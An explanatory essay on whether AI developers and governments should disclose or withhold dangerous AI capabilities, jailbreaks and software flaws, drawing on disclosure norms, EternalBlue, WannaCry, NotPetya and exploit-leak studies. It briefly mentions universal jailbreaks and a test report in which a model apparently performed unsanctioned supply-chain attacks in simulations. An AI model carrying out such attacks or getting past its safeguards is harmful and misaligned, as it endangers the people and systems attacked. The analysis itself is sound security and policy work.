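# Should AI developers and governments withhold or disclose the dangerous capabilities they discover?

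## What can be withheld, and from whom

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers, outside researchers and the government bodies that test models keep finding such capabilities. They also find ways around developers' safeguards, and the models find faults in other people's software. Whoever makes such a discovery has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

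People in computer security have faced a version of this decision for decades. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports of software flaws and brought together the people who can fix them. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the work as a loop in which the person who knows of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and who else ought to have it, until nothing is left to do and nobody is left to tell. After nearly thirty years, the centre's staff had found no single right answer to many of the questions that come up.

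### Four kinds of finding

A finder may withhold a jailbreak, an elicited capability, a set of software flaws or a model's weights. Each poses a different danger, and a different party can address it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. The model's developer is the one who can block a jailbreak, but how quickly is disputed. Google maintains that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

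An elicited capability is an ability that a model shows only when testers draw it out through prompting, tools or further training. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took five months to design their hardest cyberattack test. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in five hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a second OpenAI model also solved it, and that the institute acknowledged it was surprised by the speed of progress. Testers may also see abilities that customers never will. For the tests in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute examined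 GPT-6 Astra before its release and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what it would attempt without them. No patch removes an elicited capability, but the developer can add safeguards, and everyone else can strengthen the systems an attacker might use it against.

Models also find flaws in software that has nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one of the company's models found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and built an attack that would let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to any visitor. Anthropic could do nothing about the danger except tell the library's maintainers, who have since repaired the flaw.

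Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let about fifty partner organisations use it, but did not publish its weights. A developer can cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied.

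### Zero-days, patches and the 90-day limit

Most of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from software security. Any large program contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider read private files or take over the machine. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. A patch is a correction that the software's maker issues. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. *Zero day attack*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, applies the term to hardware as well as software.

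A patch does not protect people until they install it. A phone app can update itself within days, but some connected appliances need new internal software or physical replacement, as Householder and colleagues point out, and many never get either. Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed and why, and then attack people who have not updated.

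Coordinated disclosure means telling the party that can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. Until then, those who know of the flaw keep it secret, a period called the embargo. People used to call the practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids the phrase because makers and finders disagree about whether publishing before a patch exists or being slow to patch is irresponsible.

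Embargoes usually last 90 days, a norm that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let software makers choose the date of publication. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the deadline, the team published details after 90 days whether or not a patch was ready. Project Zero (2019), in an explanation updated in July 2025, counted 2,131 flaws that it had reported on these terms. Makers had not patched 95 of them when the details came out, so 95.5% were fixed in time. One maker's response became 40% faster over seven years, but the team has no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline in the same years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the deadline caused.

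The limit is now shrinking because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Google's Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers have the same tools. Since 13 November 2026 the team has published every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with few exceptions. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after *Policy and Disclosure*, cuts the company's own 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for a further 14 days. Google and Anthropic aim for seven days when attackers are already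 using a flaw.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how soon to publish full technical details once a patch is out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero used to do the same but no longer does. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait protects few people and gives the rest a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero had earlier argued that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw does little harm, because turning a report into a working attack takes so much skill and labour. That argument is also weaker now, because AI models supply much of both.

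A shorter deadline does not by itself add people to write patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by AI models to 680 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because some reports were only days old, others were sent unchecked and may be false alarms, and projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, several maintainers had told Anthropic by May that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

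### Between silence and full publication

Someone who finds a flaw can keep it secret from everyone. Companies sometimes enforce this with non-disclosure agreements, and some finders choose it in the hope that attackers will never learn of the flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that data on how well silence works are hard to find because the flaws aren't public. States have also stayed silent so that they could use a flaw themselves, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) did with EternalBlue, an exploit it later lost.

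The most limited form of disclosure is to tell only the party that can fix the problem. For a software flaw that is the maker, and for a jailbreak it is the model's developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies for flaws in other people's products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and its AI tools find. This approach is poorly suited to elicited capabilities. The developer often knows already because it found the capability, and the people who most need to prepare may be banks, hospitals or DNA-synthesis companies that have no part in building the model.

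Rival developers are another possible audience, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on the others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to whoever had subscribed to its subject. A government agency, for example, could receive everything related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had already called for developers to tell one another about significant risks. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to do so. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses, threats, and "capabilities of concern". The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, but Barton-Cooper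 and Gleave want them to publish how much they use the channel.

By default, Project Zero shares its vulnerability reports only with the product's maker, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and arbitrary rules about who receives the reports.

A developer may instead tell a government what it has found. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or early results from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). The agency can warn people the company could not reach, and it may also use the information for its own purposes.

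Restricted access gives vetted users the capability itself, through a model or a finding that the public does not get. Anthropic's fifty partners had such access, so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Developers and researchers can also announce that something exists but withhold the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began naming the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team reasons that merely knowing about another flaw is of little use to an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. Anthropic reveals even less. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once the company releases the details, anyone can check that they match. Householder and colleagues, however, warn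 that telling the public about a problem without telling them what to do about it can give an adversary the advantage. With an elicited capability, even an announcement without details is informative, because other laboratories learn that it can be done.

Full publication releases everything, typically including code that demonstrates the attack, and some finders do it without warning the maker first. According to CERT/CC, they argue that it lets customers demand a fix and protect themselves in the meantime, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. For model weights, full publication means letting anyone download them.

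### The two positions

People who favour secrecy argue first that publishing a flaw or jailbreak helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness than developers now allow, but even they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has blocked it. Repairs take time, and Anthropic makes exceptions to its new deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards, which can't always be fixed in a month. When Project Zero consulted the companies it reports flaws to most often, they objected that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a company that had no hope of meeting it might stop trying. States have a further reason for secrecy, because a flaw in an adversary's software gives spies and soldiers a way in, and it loses its value once the maker learns of it and users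 install the patch. On this view, a finder should tell as few people as possible until the danger has passed, and a government may be right to tell no one.

People who favour disclosure doubt that dangerous capabilities can be kept secret. What one team has found another can find, and Anthropic reports that independent rediscovery of the same flaw is becoming more common as models improve. Secrets also leak through theft, employees, suppliers and carelessness, and every additional holder raises the risk. On this view, silence mainly benefits those who already know, some of whom may be attackers, because nobody else can defend against the danger. A network manager cannot tell which patch is urgent, and a health ministry cannot prepare for a capability that only a developer knows about. Defenders tell Project Zero that they want more information about the risks they face, while attackers do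 the detailed analysis themselves. Publicity, or the prospect of it, also puts pressure on makers to act on reports they would otherwise ignore.

The strength of the case for withholding or disclosing a finding depends on who else could find it, whether it could leak, and whether anyone could fix it. A secret is worth keeping only while other people lack it, which may be years for an obscure flaw and a few months for a capability that several laboratories are close to reaching. The risk of a leak depends on how many people hold the secret, how well they guard it, and what it is. A jailbreak can fit in an email, while a model's weights are a very large file, though a stolen copy of either works as well as the original. If a maker can issue a patch in two weeks, a short embargo does the public little harm. If no one can fix the problem, the finder has to weigh helping attackers now against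 leaving everyone else unprepared when the secret gets out.

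## EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA kept and lost

The NSA found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer remotely. According to a New York Times story republished by Pulse Uganda, the agency kept the flaw to itself for more than five years, until a breach forced it to tell Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that the agency used the exploit for five years. Microsoft had a patch by March 2017, so the NSA probably found the flaw by early 2012.

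The NSA kept EternalBlue secret because it was so productive. One former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and other former staff said the agency never seriously considered alerting Microsoft. There is no public account of which targets the exploit gave access to or what the government did with the information, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the damage that followed.

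Some people who knew about the exploit also saw the danger. One told the Post that if a target discovered it and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". American officials and soldiers used Windows too, so by keeping the flaw secret, the NSA left their computers vulnerable along with everyone else's. The US government reviews such flaws through its equities process, which weighs their value for intelligence against this risk.

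### Theft, warning and patch

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools; De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* lists press coverage from 15 August. These first tools attacked products from networking equipment makers such as Cisco and Fortinet. Dark Reading's *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (2016) reports that the NSA had not told the manufacturers about the leak because its sensors had detected no misuse of the tools. But a sensor can only detect an attack that passes through a network it watches, so this was weak evidence that nobody was misusing them.

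How the tools got out is still uncertain. Under the US investigation's main theory, an NSA operative carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Deccan Chronicle's *Probe of leaked US NSA hacking tools examines operative's 'mistake'* attributes this account to four people with direct knowledge of the investigation, who spoke to Reuters. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an NSA employee had accepted responsibility, but investigators were still asking whether the employee had acted deliberately and whether a colleague had made matters worse.

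Even if that theory is right about the tools published in August 2016, it may not explain how the group got EternalBlue, which it released eight months later. A New York Times investigation, carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, reported only that the group had "somehow obtained" the agency's tools. It also reported that in April 2017 the Shadow Brokers publicly and correctly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had blogged about them, as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit, a job he had never disclosed. The group evidently had inside information, which could have come from a disloyal employee or from a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the agency.

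Once NSA officials learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue, they warned Microsoft about the flaw, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The date of the warning is not public. A late, urgent warning might explain why Microsoft skipped its usual patch release in February 2017, but this is a guess. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, according to its description of the update, *MS17-010* (2017).

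Goodin also reports that the officials failed to convey to the outside world how serious the flaw was. Notices from that week support this. US-CERT's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), which the US government's computer emergency team issued on 16 March, encouraged people to install the patch but did not mention a stolen exploit. Trend Micro's *Exploits & Vulnerabilities*, the security company's review of the month's patches, singled out a different flaw in Windows file sharing and mentioned the EternalBlue patch afterwards as a second update for the same component. A hospital technician with two months of patches to install had little reason to start with the EternalBlue patch.

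The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. An account quoted by Snopes (2017) describes almost 300 megabytes of material, including finished exploits for many versions of Windows and a program for launching them. Microsoft had released the patch 31 days earlier. Patched computers were safe from EternalBlue, but criminals could now attack the rest without the skill to find the flaw or write the exploit.

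### WannaCry

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It used a modified version of EternalBlue, so it could spread between unpatched machines without anyone opening an attachment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative attributes the attack to North Korea. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch", a web address that copies of WannaCry tried to contact, and machines infected afterwards did not lock.

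The National Health Service (NHS) in England was one of WannaCry's biggest casualties, though the attackers had not singled it out. WannaCry locked devices at 595 GP practices and at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, in some cases because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was more than 19,000. The National Audit Office found no NHS organisation that had paid the ransom.

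Estimates of WannaCry's cost to the NHS vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts it at £92 million, including £73 million for IT work, nearly all of it after the attack. The department had no systematic data, so it assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of care for one week, and estimated the repair work from each organisation's size and the severity of its disruption. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead. It found that admissions at the infected trusts fell by about 6% that week, and valued the lost activity at £5.9 million, excluding GP practices and the cost of repairs.

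It is harder to establish whether anybody died because of WannaCry. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that hospitals affected by the attack had a higher mortality index in 2017. This association is weak evidence that the attack killed people, because a week of disruption seems unlikely to change a year's figures much. Poorly equipped hospitals may also have been more likely both to be infected and to lose patients for other reasons.

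NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling NHS organisations to install the patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so, and NHS Digital had no power to make them. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have patched them. Even without the patch, organisations could have kept WannaCry out by changing the settings of the firewalls between their local networks and the internet. A minority of the infected devices ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. The company took extra steps to help users of its older systems only after the attack had begun.

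### NotPetya

On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, EternalBlue did further damage as part of a program called NotPetya. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that the attackers planted NotPetya in accounting software that companies in Ukraine used to report their taxes, and that it spread to multinational firms through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Inside a company's network, NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter unpatched computers. It then used a second tool, Mimikatz, to take passwords from their memory, which let it enter patched computers too. NotPetya resembled ransomware, but the attackers had kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the files. Their aim was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices.

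The British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. A US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. Russia has denied responsibility, and the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* notes that no court has tested the charges.

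The most reliable figures for the damage come from the victims' own accounts. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies whose reported losses add up to about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The eight companies' customers, who could not get their goods or services, lost a further $7.3 billion, which Crosignani and colleagues call a conservative estimate. That figure depends heavily on the method. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reports that the first version of the study put it at $15 billion. Some of the harm did not appear in company accounts. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computer systems its heart specialists,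 radiologists and surgeons relied on.

The figure usually quoted for NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, which CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives as an upper estimate. The White House put the damage at "billions of dollars". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article gives the same $10 billion total but accounts for only $4.9 billion of it, including $1 billion for FedEx, two and a half times the loss that Crosignani and colleagues list. The evidence supports little more precision than a range of roughly $2 billion to $10 billion in direct losses.

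Ukraine's share of the damage is also uncertain. Axios, citing the security company ESET, put it at 80%. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article puts Ukraine's losses at no more than $560 million and reports, citing ESET, that 75% of the infections were there. The figures are compatible if ESET was counting infected machines rather than financial losses.

### What earlier disclosure would have changed

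In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published within days of WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping, selling or using them. Microsoft had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, because the flaw was in the company's own product. But Smith accepted that Microsoft bore the first responsibility, and added that customers shared it, since so many computers were still unpatched two months after the fix.

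The harm came from late disclosure, theft and slow patching together, though accounts usually focus on the government's hoarding of the flaw. Without the theft, the makers of WannaCry would have needed to find the flaw themselves or use another one. If the NHS had installed the patch in the 59 days it was available before the attack, most of its computers would have been protected from WannaCry.

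If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft could have fixed it in Windows XP, which it still supported, as well as in newer versions. Over the next five years, people would have installed updates and replaced old computers, leaving far fewer machines exposed, even among owners who paid no attention to security. Some would have remained, because the NHS was still running XP in 2017, three years after the government had told trusts to plan their move away from it. WannaCry would probably have been much smaller, since NHS Digital found that every infected organisation had the same vulnerability, but the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence from the exploit.

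The NSA had less to lose by disclosing EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016. It then had reason to fear that the group held more of its tools, and an exploit becomes less useful to its owner and more dangerous to everyone else when a rival also has it. If the agency had warned Microsoft that month, and Microsoft had produced a patch within Project Zero's 90-day deadline, users would have had the patch by mid-November, about six months before WannaCry instead of two. It is unclear how much of this delay was the NSA's fault, because the public does not know when the agency realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools.

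A blunter public warning in March 2017 might have led some organisations to patch sooner. It would also have encouraged other attackers to study the patch, although the Shadow Brokers released a finished exploit a month later. Publicity seems to have limits, since NotPetya still got into unpatched machines in June, 46 days after WannaCry had drawn more attention to the flaw than any official notice could. Many companies reportedly delay updates because they fear that a change to Windows will interfere with their other software.

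Earlier disclosure would have helped less against NotPetya than against WannaCry. The attackers did not need EternalBlue to get into companies through the tax software, and a single unpatched computer holding the right passwords could expose a whole network of patched ones. It is unclear how far NotPetya would have spread using stolen passwords alone.

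## How often secret exploits are rediscovered or stolen

The NSA lost EternalBlue to thieves, but a holder can also lose a secret without a breach if someone else studies the same software and finds the same flaw. Security researchers call this rediscovery. It exposes one flaw at a time, while a theft can take a whole collection at once. Software makers' records give some idea of how often rediscovery happens, but outsiders learn of a theft only if the thief publishes the exploits, uses them carelessly or gets caught.

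The risks of rediscovery and theft shorten the time a secret exploit is worth keeping. But if rivals rarely find the same flaws, reporting a flaw to the software's maker does little to protect the public.

### One group's exploits over 14 years

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of zero-day exploits, which outsiders almost never see. It belonged to a group of exploit developers whom they call Busby to protect its identity. Some of Busby's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a rough stand-in for what a capable state might hold. The collection contained 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

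Three analysts read Busby's code and notes to work out when its researchers had found each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, mailing lists and the wider web for signs that someone else had found it. Any public mention counted, even if the poster thought the flaw was an ordinary bug. By March 2016, outsiders had found and published about 40% of the collection.

Many of the exploits were still secret at that point, so Ablon and Bogart could not simply average how long the exploits had lasted. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method needs a starting date and a clear outcome for each exploit, and they had both for 127 exploits. They estimated that a quarter of such exploits become public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three-quarters within 9.53 years. They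 estimated the average life at 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. That average is partly an extrapolation, because they assumed a constant risk of discovery and extended the curve beyond their data.

They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted a long or short life. Exploits for open-source programs lasted about as long as exploits for closed ones, and the type of flaw made no clear difference, although a sample of 127 could easily be too small to reveal a moderate effect. An agency could not have used these results to pick out the flaws that were safest to keep.

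The study's most quoted figure is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Ablon and Bogart calculated the share that a hypothetical holder would lose each year if they removed publicly known exploits annually, and the median was 5.76%. For a holder who does this every 90 days, the median loss in each 90-day period was 0.87%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years. If outsiders had a constant 5.76% chance of finding a given exploit each year, the average exploit would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13.5%.

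The gap arises partly because the two calculations include different exploits. The survival analysis omits exploits whose fate was unclear and those whose flaw programmers accidentally removed when rewriting the code. The yearly figure keeps both groups in the total, which lowers the percentage. The median also doesn't show how high the rate was in the worst years, and the standard deviation across years, 6.79 percentage points, was larger than the median. With 30-day periods the median falls to zero, but some flaws could still be found within a month.

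### Duplicate reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied flaws reported to software makers. They obtained records for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco talked to them but did not provide records. The study included only flaws that the makers rated high or critical, plus medium ones for OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it, one of which could be the maker's own staff or automated testing system.

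| Software | Period | Flaws examined | Flaws with a duplicate report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures, from October 2017. The version Herr and colleagues released that July covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year, according to the security site Naked Security. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates itself, and other duplicates were repeat reports from one person. The team then checked the Chrome records by hand and rechecked the Firefox data, which lowered the Firefox rate from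 17.1% to 14%.

The other mistake concerned the NSA. In their original summary, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an outside estimate of the agency's stockpile to suggest that rediscovery of flaws the NSA kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew the claim because nobody outside government knows which kinds of flaw the NSA keeps, or whether they resemble the ones in the study.

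In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, and only 10 of the 195 Chrome cases took longer than six months. This is partly because nobody earns credit for reporting a flaw again once a patch is out, so the count effectively stops. The 12.7% is therefore closer to the chance that a second person reports a flaw while the maker is fixing it than to a yearly risk, although Herr and colleagues present their rates as yearly. Other people have much longer to find a flaw that an agency keeps secret for five years.

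Poor record-keeping also hides some rediscoveries. In 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so OpenSSL's 3.5% rediscovery rate, which is based on just two duplicates, is probably too low.

Other errors push the rates up. Some people report one flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. Researchers also follow each other to whichever program has just produced an interesting flaw, so their discoveries aren't fully independent.

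### Why the two studies differ

Busby's researchers wanted flaws that would make good weapons, while the people who found the flaws studied in *Taking Stock* were willing to tell the software's maker, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two communities may also search differently. Many public bug hunters use fuzzing, or bombarding a program with junk data until it crashes, which tends to find different flaws than reading the code does. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that outsiders rediscovered one of its flaws less than once a year.

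The studies also covered different software. Herr and colleagues report that about 60% of Busby's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, whereas all four of their own sources covered open-source software. Openness is probably not the main reason for the gap, because Busby's exploits lasted about as long in open programs as in closed ones. The programs' popularity may matter more, since Chrome, Firefox and Android attract many researchers and their makers pay for reports of flaws.

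The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart tracked exploits, some of which chain several flaws together. Such an exploit can fail when outsiders find any one of its flaws, which makes rediscovery look more common. But Ablon and Bogart could count a discovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a flaw that the software's maker fixed quietly or that another government was also hiding. Herr and colleagues could count two private reports of the same flaw.

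Correcting the figures removes much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. In July 2017, the rediscovery rate appeared to be about 6% in one study and 15% to 20% in the other. The revised rate in *Taking Stock* is 12.7%, and Busby's survival figures imply about 13.5% a year. These figures are close partly by coincidence, because they measure different things over different periods. The studies still disagree about the first few months. Within three months, second finders had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. The average exploit lifetime in Busby's data implies only about 3.5% over the same period, and the published median is lower still.

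Critics of government secrecy worry most that adversaries working in secret will find the same flaws, and neither study measured how often this happens. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about Ablon and Bogart, who measured how often flaws become public. Ablon and Bogart accept that the overlap between two spy agencies could be higher than their figure, because the agencies use similar methods. It could also be lower, because each agency needs only a few exploits for any one target.

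The Shadow Brokers' release gives limited evidence about a real government collection. Herr and colleagues note that it included five serious flaws, one of which someone else had already been exploiting and the product's maker had patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

### Known leaks

People besides the Shadow Brokers have obtained exploits without the holder's permission. The table lists other known cases by the date they became public.

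| Made public | Holder | Route | Delay before discovery | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company | Outside intruder | The intruder announced the theft | Criminals used a stolen exploit within days |
| March 2017 | CIA ("Vault 7") | Employee | About 11 months | A modified version of one tool appeared in 2022 |
| May 2019 | Equation Group | Probably captured during an attack | About three years after first known reuse | Chinese group Buckeye used the tools from March 2016 |
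| December 2020 | FireEye, a US security company | Tampered software update | At most about nine months | None known when FireEye announced the theft |
| February 2021 | Equation Group | Unknown, possibly captured during an attack | Six to seven years after the copy | Chinese group APT31 used the exploit from about 2015 to 2017 |
| October 2025 | Trenchant, a US exploit developer | Its general manager | Up to three years | The buyer was a Russian broker; further use is uncertain |
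| March 2026 | Uncertain (Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit) | Unknown | Unknown; in use for at least a year | Suspected Russian spies, then criminals |

Insiders caused two of the most damaging losses. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools in April 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the tools in March 2017. In an internal review, the agency admitted that it might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept the theft secret.

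Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, its general manager, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. Williams reportedly led the company's investigation into the leak. The US Department of Justice put the company's loss at $35 million. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to just over seven years in prison.

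Outsiders stole from both Hacking Team and FireEye, with very different results. Hacking Team's intruder published about 400 gigabytes of internal files, including exploits for unknown flaws in Adobe Flash. Criminals started using one of these exploits before Adobe could issue a patch. The tools stolen from FireEye, which it used to test its clients' defences, contained no zero-days, so the company had relatively little to lose by disclosing the theft. It announced the theft itself and published hundreds of signatures to help others detect the tools.

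A state can also lose an exploit by using it. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye had been using versions of tools from Equation Group, a hacking team widely believed to belong to the NSA, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely seen the tools in an attack and rebuilt them from the traces. In February 2021 the security company Check Point reported that APT31 had copied an Equation Group exploit for Windows by 2014. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, after the defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported it. An agency can avoid this risk by leaving an exploit unused, but then it gains no intelligence from the exploit.

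Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones, shows that exploits can spread among very different attackers. Google's analysts reported in March 2026 that it contained 23 exploits, which attackers could combine in five ways to take over a phone. The analysts had first seen parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. Later that year, suspected Russian spies planted the kit on Ukrainian websites, and criminals based in China then used it to steal cryptocurrency. By then it no longer worked on up-to-date iPhones.

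Google did not establish how Coruna spread. Former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. That would fit with Williams's sales, but nobody has publicly shown that he sold those exploits.

### What the known leaks can establish

The table can't be used to calculate a leak rate, because nobody outside the intelligence world knows how many governments and companies hold exploits, or how many each holds. The table also includes only thefts that somebody noticed and made public. A careful spy who steals an exploit has good reason to keep the theft secret, as the CIA's review recognised.

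The table still gives a minimum rate of loss. Counting the NSA, five known holders suffered losses that came to light between 2015 and 2025: Hacking Team, the NSA, the CIA, FireEye and Trenchant. If there were 50 comparable holders throughout those 11 years, an average of at least 0.9% of them lost exploits or attack tools each year. If there were only ten, the minimum was 4.5%. The true rate must be higher if any thefts went unnoticed, but the table doesn't show how much higher.

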